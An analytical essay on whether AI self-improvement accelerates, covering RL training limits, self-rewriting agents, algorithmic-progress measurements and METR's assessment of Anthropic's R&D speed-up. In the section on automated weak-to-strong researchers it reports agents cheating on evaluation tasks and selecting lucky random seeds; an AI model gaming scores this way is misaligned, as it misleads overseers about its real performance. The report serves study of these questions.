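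This doesn't prove that training produced new methods, because a sample of 16 answers can easily miss a rare one. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen coverage just by making a rare method more common. If the base model uses the only method that works once in 4,096 attempts, it has a 22 per cent chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training makes the method 16 times as common, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Coverage narrows when training makes methods that suit the practice problems more common and the method that a new problem requires rarer.

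The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar compromise in the field. Reinforcement learning tends to sharpen performance where the base model already succeeds, and it may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. I think the evidence supports this view, which makes Yue and colleagues' target less fixed than it first appears. The base model limits what the next round of training can reach, but that round can move the limit, so a later round may reach further.

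### Training for longer

The chip company NVIDIA used a training method called ProRL to test whether the limits came from stopping training too early. It trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) credits ProRL with finding solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

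*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports, however, that the model's performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and that its mathematics scores fell when the same training continued. Progress resumed when the researchers raised the number of attempts at each question from 16 to 512.

More attempts help because training tends to move probability away from correct answers that the model doesn't sample. If a correct answer has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, 16 attempts miss it 85 per cent of the time, while 512 miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, small samples made some correct choices less likely, and very large samples eliminated the problem.

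Progress resumed with the same base model and verifier, so the first plateau came from the training recipe. This result fits a series of fixed targets. People made the change that raised the target, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found that change itself.

### The upper limit of a training run

Khatri and colleagues measured such limits directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. If R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R is the pass rate after an amount C of training compute, and A is the upper limit, their curve is

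R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. In one of the best recipes tested, B was about 2. At that value, the model has made 80 per cent of its gain at twice M and 94 per cent at four times M. More compute brings the pass rate closer to A but never past it.

The curve predicted later training well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 hours followed it closely. They then changed parts of the recipe to find out which of them affected the limit:

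| Change | Effect on the upper limit | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little consistent effect |
| Different formula for learning from each answer | Much higher | Faster |
| Longer answers allowed | Higher | Slower at first |
| More questions in each batch | Higher | Slower at first |
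| Generating answers continuously during training | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | About the same | About the same |

The limit in a single run is a fixed target that depends on both the model and the training recipe. It isn't simply the top of the scale, because 0.61 is well below a perfect pass rate. It doesn't seem to come from the verifier either, since the problems have known answers.

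A better builder could still raise its successor's target by finding a better training recipe. One small engineering change, carrying out part of the calculation more precisely, raised the target by nine points, which more hours of training on the old recipe couldn't have done.

But the benefits of improvements to a recipe may not add up. After combining their best choices, Khatri and colleagues reverted each one in turn. Most of these versions reached nearly the same limit and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. For example, more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the rest of the recipe was in place, though it still helped a larger one. So several of the improvements may fix the same weakness, in which case adding up their separate benefits would overestimate the next generation's gains.

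The shape of the curve also needs some caution, because Cheng and colleagues derive similar S-shaped curves from their own theory only as local approximations. In their tests, the early curve predicted later training more or less well depending on the practice problems and the subject.

### Tasks that get harder with the learner

Even with an exact verifier, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts get the same result, because the training algorithm learns from differences between attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, there is an 85 per cent chance that all 16 are correct. If it succeeds half the time, it almost never gets all 16 right. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. To address this, Khatri and colleagues removed any question that the model already answered correctly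 at least 90 per cent of the time.

AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against its own latest version, which was always about as strong as it was. A fixed opponent would soon have been too weak for it to learn from. The rules of the game determined the winner exactly, so no game was scored wrongly.

AlphaZero's training also improved its judgement of individual moves. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead to where they might lead. The search usually chose better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict those choices. A better network made the next search better. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the verifier kept improving along with the solver, so the gap between them didn't close after two or three rounds.

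AlphaZero is the best historical example of a self-improvement loop that went far beyond human ability. Its gains depended on the current player's ability, as in the proportional model, but perfect play is the limit in chess, so its overall course is closer to growth towards a distant limit. The loop also relied on every game ending in a clear result, and most work in AI research produces no such score within a few hours.

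Some language-model loops are designed to reproduce this by having the model write its own tasks. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, a model writes small programming problems and a computer runs the code to check its solutions. R-Zero, also from 2025, uses two copies of a model. One copy earns rewards for writing questions that are difficult but not impossible for the other, and R-Zero treats the second copy's most frequent answer to each question as correct.

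Checking an answer by running a program gives the same result whatever the model predicts, whereas checking it by majority vote can turn a common mistake into a training target. This is more of a problem on harder questions, where the most frequent answer is more likely to be wrong. That may be why accuracy peaked so early in the similar loop that Wang and colleagues studied, even though the supply of tasks could keep growing.

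An exact checker doesn't guarantee useful tasks either. A model could write endless programming problems of a kind it already understands, or problems so strange that solving them helps with nothing else. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because playing chess well against itself took almost the same skill as playing well against anyone else.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

Another kind of loop improves the program around the model without changing the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own scaffolding. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, so a new agent can descend from any of them. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

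Better scaffolding can make the agent better at editing scaffolding, so the loop is recursive in the broad sense used here. But Zhang and colleagues point out that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on outside benchmarks and human-designed evaluation criteria. In simpler loops, where a model criticises and revises its own answers, improvement levels off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes the answers worse.

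These results fit the fixed-target model, though the scaffolding loop has at least two possible limits. The model may be unable to use better tools, or the benchmark may stop distinguishing good changes from bad ones. To find out which limit applies, researchers could run the loop with a stronger model on the same benchmark, then with the old model on a broader benchmark, and see which change leads to further improvement.

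Newer designs also try to improve the test. Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents but stay stable for a period while the agents compete. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do instead of using only the agent's own score. This estimate is closer to measuring the ability that self-improvement requires, because an agent that scores well today may be a poor starting point for further changes.

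Changing the evaluator makes progress harder to measure, though. If an agent scores 60 on last month's test and 70 on a new one, it may have improved or the new test may be easier. To find out whether the gains were growing, constant or shrinking, researchers would have to give every generation the same separate test, one that neither the agents nor the evaluators could change.

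## Whether gains carry over to more capable systems

Researchers usually test a new training method on a small model first, because a laboratory can test hundreds of ideas on a model that trains in ten minutes but can do only a few runs at full size. Self-improvement, however, depends on whether the method works at full size. If an AI finds a change that halves the cost of training a small model but does nothing for a large one, the change will not improve its successor.

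The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method raises algorithmic efficiency at a given amount of training compute. In this made-up example, three ideas look identical in the smallest test:

| Training compute | Constant gain | Growing gain | Fading gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 16 | 1.13 |

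Suppose a laboratory finds one idea per generation and uses ten times as much compute each time. If each idea multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2 at every scale, efficiency doubles each generation, as in the proportional model. Now suppose each idea gives a factor of 2 only at the scale where the laboratory finds it, and the gain fades at larger scales as in the last column. The combined gain then runs 2, 3, 3.75, 4.2 and never reaches 4.8, so efficiency approaches a fixed target even though the laboratory keeps finding ideas at the same rate.

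Growing gains can mislead in the opposite direction. A laboratory that makes one discovery and then only buys chips will measure gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. This looks like proportional growth, but the gains would stop if the laboratory stopped buying chips.

### The innovations behind pretraining progress

A few growing gains of this kind may account for much of past algorithmic progress, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

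Researchers started with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and reversed its refinements one at a time to measure how much extra compute each reversal required. Most refinements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that the Transformer replaced), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

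The group then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here loss is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would have. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the Transformer's gain grows with the 0.28th power of the compute an LSTM would need, so it nearly doubles each time that compute rises tenfold. Within the range of the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at an easy level of performance to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, it reaches 352.

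The other growing gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Under their formula, ten times the compute means a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally. By 2023, following the newer advice gave a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else in the reconstruction gave a further 2.6-fold gain.

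These figures multiply to a total gain of about 3,360 times over eleven years, or a factor of 2.1 a year. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20 times, or a factor of about 1.3 a year. Cunningham and colleagues take somewhat higher rates from this research, 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier, but their rates also increase with scale.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument, because it goes from models with 29 million weights to the largest training runs of 2023. If the true gap between the two exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than the measured one, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two growing gains still account for most of the total in either case. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and they point out that few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might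 narrow the gap.

They also make a point about measurement that I find more important than any of the multipliers. Some recent Transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Suppose this design is always worth a factor of 2 over an ordinary Transformer, and developers train a series of such models with more compute each year. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays the same. Algorithmic progress measured against an old method can therefore be fast even if nobody finds anything new.

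### Some gains fade and others grow

Better data may have contributed more than better models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which Patel and Han took one model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, six years of improvement produced a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes.

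The joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, while the product of the separate gains is 44. In both this experiment and the one on small Transformers, the combined gain was only about a third of the product. An AI that tested its ideas one by one and multiplied the gains would expect a much better successor than it got.

Patel and Han doubt that either of their figures would hold for a large model. The factor of 12 may shrink with size, because poor text harms a small model with little capacity, while a large one has room to learn from almost everything. The factor of 3.7 may grow, because many changes to model recipes are meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, and these save no compute in a small run that would have finished anyway.

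Some methods help more as compute grows, and others help less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which estimated gains of 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute, so the constant factor of 2 is probably too low. Another study found that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when compute is sufficient.

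The gains from better optimisers, the procedures that decide how to adjust each weight after an error, can shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers at several model sizes. The best newer type trained a model with 0.1 billion weights 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but a model with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. This fading may be specific to some versions of an optimiser. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), an optimiser called Muon did worse as models grew, while a variant, D-Muon, performed consistently at every size.

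This matters if AI researchers improve software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought uses projections to 2025 by Gundlach's team, in which algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer. The usual estimates of r, the return to research, don't distinguish between these two rates. If r is 1 when efficiency doubles every 7 months, the same research effort with a 13-month doubling time implies an r of about 0.54, well below the threshold for acceleration.

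The opposite conclusion is also possible. If each level of compute has its own stock of useful ideas, researchers have hardly begun to explore those that work at the largest scales. AI systems that took over research at that point might find many improvements quickly. Forethought thinks scale dependence could support either view. The pessimistic inference is better supported, though, because it starts from measurements, while the optimistic one relies on discoveries that may not exist.

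### Improvements that AI systems found

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, training became 11 per cent faster. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the small model had 12 layers and the larger one had 24.

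The changes still helped in a model twice as deep. To find out whether their benefit grows, shrinks or stays constant as models get larger, we'd need the same measurement on the small model and on at least one model much larger than the deeper one.

A group that searched for better training data did test its results at five sizes. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had an agent write programs that choose about 2.6 per cent of the documents in a very large text collection. The agent judged each program by training a model with 125 million weights on some of the documents it chose. One search tried to lower the model's loss on new text, and another tried to raise its average score on 22 standard tests. This table compares the best program from each search with choosing documents at random:

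| Model size | Reduction in loss (first program) | Gain on the tests, in points (second program) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 0.0009 | 1.0 |
| 286 million | 0.0004 | 0.3 |
| 537 million | 0.0004 | −0.4 |
| 897 million | −0.0003 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.0010 | 1.2 |

The first program's small advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage. The second program's results show no clear trend. Its gain at the largest size is uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, and the program's scores at that size typically varied by about 1.3 points from run to run. The agent's task was also hard because NVIDIA had already filtered the collection carefully. Three selection methods designed by people gave a higher loss than random choice at every size.

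Gains may carry over to longer training more easily than to larger models. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine goals, such as making a model smaller or cutting the memory it needs, and allowed ten minutes of training per experiment. They then used the collected discoveries in a new search for the best possible model and trained the result for an hour. With equal compute, this model reached a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the model from the original program, and it also predicted new text better. The two models were essentially the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how the discoveries would affect a larger one.

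Chen and colleagues also ran the same search procedures with two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With a simple procedure that tries one change at a time, Opus 5 did better on eight of the nine goals. With an evolutionary procedure called GEAR, Astra did better on five. If changing the procedure can reverse which model does better, researchers will have to test each model with several procedures to learn how the gain depends on the model's ability.

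### Teaching a stronger student

A builder can also affect its successor by judging examples for it to learn from. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's answers. Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising future AI systems smarter than themselves. A similar situation arises in every generation of self-improvement if each system helps train a better one.

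The standard measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80. If the student scores 72 after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

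Rearranging the formula gives

student's score = teacher's score + PGR × (ceiling − teacher's score)

This is the fixed-target rule, with the ceiling as T and the PGR as s, the share of the gap that training closes. If the PGR doesn't depend on the teacher, raising the teacher's score by 10 points raises the student's by 10 × (1 − PGR), so the teacher's level matters less when the training method is better. The student gains 7.7 points at a PGR of 0.23 and 0.3 points at a PGR of 0.97.

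A student can beat the teacher whose answers it learned from because the teacher's random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative, gets 60 per cent of them right and makes its mistakes at random. If the student can see that 101 reviews are all alike, the teacher's most common label for them is right about 98 per cent of the time.

But if the teacher misreads every sarcastic review, training the student on more of those labels only reinforces the mistake. How far a student can surpass its teacher therefore depends on how random the teacher's mistakes are and how well the student can recognise which cases belong together. A more capable student should be better at recognising them, which gives a successor some protection from its builder's weaknesses.

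### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better methods of weak-to-strong training. The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $22 an hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

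Several of the agents' methods are designed to find the teacher's mistakes. One scores each example partly by whether its label matches those of similar examples, with similarity measured in the student's internal representation. Training the student on the higher-scoring half reached a PGR of 0.75. This is much like the method used with the film reviews. Another method, which reached 0.93, uses a pattern found inside the student that separates true answers from false ones, and gives more weight to examples where this pattern and the teacher agree.

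The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to find random seeds that happened to score well. People also contributed ideas by giving each agent a different research direction to start from. When the agents had to choose their own directions, they soon settled on a few, such as self-training, and ended with a lower score. Even so, I think the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be explained by extra hours alone.

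Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new tasks, adjusting only their numerical settings. The most effective one reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging mathematics and 0.47 in judging computer code, which was still twice the human result, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). The second method also worked for mathematics but failed for code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

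The agents might have done better on both subjects if they had searched on them directly, but Wen and colleagues kept those tasks for testing because the agents found ways to cheat on them. In mathematics, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it could score well without learning anything from the teacher.

The group tried a method once on a full-size system, Claude Sonnet 4. They chose one with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The method uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and Sonnet 4's preferences on the new data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they made the model choose A or B at once instead of letting it reason first.

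One failed attempt that didn't use the best available method is weak evidence that the agents' discoveries don't carry over. But there is still no example of one of these discoveries improving a full-size model. The agents were also far more capable than the models they worked on, so their results don't show that a system can improve a successor more capable than itself.

### Learning from a stronger teacher

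In distillation, developers train a smaller or cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, which transfers gains to weaker systems. Open models have been getting roughly three times as efficient to run each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that to distillation. If so, the rapid progress of small models is weaker evidence of fast algorithmic discovery than it seems, because a better large model can be distilled into better small ones even if the distillation method stays the same.

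But a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The small Llama model did slightly worse on GSM8K after learning from DeepSeek-V3 than after learning only from its own answers. A teacher's general ability poorly predicts the quality of its answers on a particular task.

A student may also be unable to use correct answers. Suppose a strong teacher's solutions are right 95 per cent of the time and take ten steps, while a weaker teacher's are right 70 per cent of the time and take three. If the student carries out each step correctly 80 per cent of the time, it gets about 10 per cent of problems right with the strong teacher's method and 36 per cent with the weaker one's. In this example the student's capacity is the limit, so making the strong teacher more accurate would hardly help. Rewriting its solutions in fewer steps would help a great deal, so a stronger teacher could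 still improve the student's results if it were able to do that.

Distillation alone also can't sustain a self-improvement loop, because a student that imitates its teacher perfectly only reaches the teacher's level. In weak-to-strong training, the student can end up well above its teacher. But even a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 only brings the student to its ceiling, which depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining. To raise that ceiling, a builder has to improve pretraining, where the largest known gains from better algorithms have needed more and more compute.

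## What AI laboratories' own records show

Outsiders can experiment on small models, but only a laboratory can measure how quickly its largest systems improve. In 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to outside researchers, and METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. One team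 member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and other internal data. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the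 next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Readers can check only part of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. With those and figures for research effort, outsiders could have estimated r, the return to research, for a leading laboratory.

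Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His defence is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR for the 80 per cent figure. The index estimate is easier to check, because METR published the chart and critics have replotted it.

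### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from METR's preferred method. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A fairly small error could produce a difference of this size. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and put the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If the scores around October 2025 were four points too low, correcting them would raise the earlier rate to nearly 18 points a year and lower the later one to 25, so the acceleration would fall from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4.

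The index also covers only work that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI partly supports this warning. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, kept rising in a straight line. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

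METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, and it thinks the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, the acceleration is the extra 1. On the simplest reading of METR's guess, AI supplies 0.8 of that and other causes supply 0.2. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

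This figure depends heavily on the total acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.3, AI adds 0.24 to the old rate. If it is 3, AI adds 1.6, nearly seven times as much. The 80 per cent is also uncertain.

Hiring is another possible cause. METR quotes 11 researchers at Anthropic, and dprkay notes that two of them mention hiring, one as the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but a laboratory can also speed up research by spending more on experiments or on running agents.

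Hiring can make the index climb steeply even if greater AI ability adds little, and the published evidence is not enough to separate the two effects. METR had some of the records that might help separate them, but Anthropic kept those records private.

### What the three models predict

The index's slope measures progress per year, so shorter generations alone could have doubled it. If each generation adds a fixed 15 points, the index rises by 15 points a year when a generation takes a year, and by 30 when it takes six months.

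To compare the models, suppose instead that generation time stays constant and Anthropic's index is now rising by 29 points a year. The index's zero is arbitrary, so the proportional column of this table places zero about 42 points below the October 2026 level to make capability double every year. The last column places the target 40 points above the October 2026 level.

| Months after October 2026 | Points gained with fixed increments | With proportional gains | With a fixed target |
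|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 29 | 41.8 | 20.6 |
| 24 | 58 | 125.5 | 30.6 |

After three months, all the predictions are within 1.3 points of one another, too close to tell apart using the index. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model every two months and each score is typically off by three points. Even if we knew today's slope exactly, we would need scores from five more models to distinguish fixed increments from this version of proportional gains, with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other.

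But the slope could be anywhere from about 23 to 43 points a year, given METR's interval. If we also have to estimate the slope from the new models, we need eight of them, or 16 months, to detect the rise. A slower rise would take longer.

Anthropic may produce models more often than this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data include three unreleased systems whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. More scores would help, but some may not be independent. Two of the unreleased systems share dates with public models, and dprkay believes each pair comes from the same pretrained model. If so, an unusually good pretraining run would raise both scores in a pair.

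### One step or a continuing rise

A single large jump can look like faster growth. If a model usually gains 15 points a year and a one-off improvement adds 14 more, it gains 29 that year. The next year's gain would return to 15.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the difference between the two models' index scores into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours to about 87 hours.

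In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support the theory of a jump with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that theory hard to maintain, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

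However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the chart well. If the faster growth begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using the new model, the figure becomes 1.69. In both versions, part of what METR measured as a doubled rate was a jump that might not happen again.

The chart may also show some models catching up with others. The models outside the Mythos line have recently improved by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, so the two lines would soon cross if both rates continued. One explanation is that Anthropic now distils the larger Mythos models into the others, which therefore approach a level set by a stronger teacher. That would be fixed-target growth, though dprkay thinks distillation explains only part of the pattern.

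A lasting increase in the rate of progress could still be a one-time event. nostalgebraist (2024) compared companies in a November 2026 reply to METR, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025.

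Each company therefore sped up once. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were still too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

This is the best argument against reading the doubled rate as evidence of proportional gains. It explains the size and timing of the change, and it is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR's account also needs to explain why, on nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's public models have kept to roughly the same straight line since 2024, even though OpenAI's use of agents in research has grown enormously in 2026.

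One reply is that OpenAI may have stronger models that it hasn't released, and Anthropic's unreleased models were the ones that ruled out a simple jump. Another is that the cause that started the acceleration in 2025 need not be the one that sustains it in 2026. As Anthropic gets used to large-scale reinforcement learning, the gains from it may shrink while gains from AI assistance grow, leaving the slope unchanged for a while.

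If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should continue in a straight line until the company finds its next big improvement. If AI assistance is now the main cause and grows with capability, the line should bend upwards. dprkay suspects that it has already begun to bend, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that a straight line also fits.

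### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In October 2026, those who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The answers came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

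Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, software progress would speed up by much less than 12 times. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with compute for experiments fixed, having 12 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1, and having the same researchers work 12 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 3.5. The polls and the index are therefore closer than they appear. But the agreement may be a coincidence, and a model that staff began to use in the autumn can have contributed very little to the systems already on METR's chart.

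The earlier report of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview raises similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI tools in exchange for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers this very unlikely.

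Surveys outside Anthropic show smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the level of risk.

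Code output is a measure of productivity that doesn't depend on opinions. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree.

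The increase in research depends on the weight given to code and on how much of the new code is padding. If code has a weight, or exponent, of one third in research output and nothing else changes, eight times as much code produces 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If half the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and research rises by a factor of about 1.6. If code has a weight of one half and none of it is padding, research rises by a factor of about 2.8.

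Anthropic's official estimates have been closer to the index than to the polls. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

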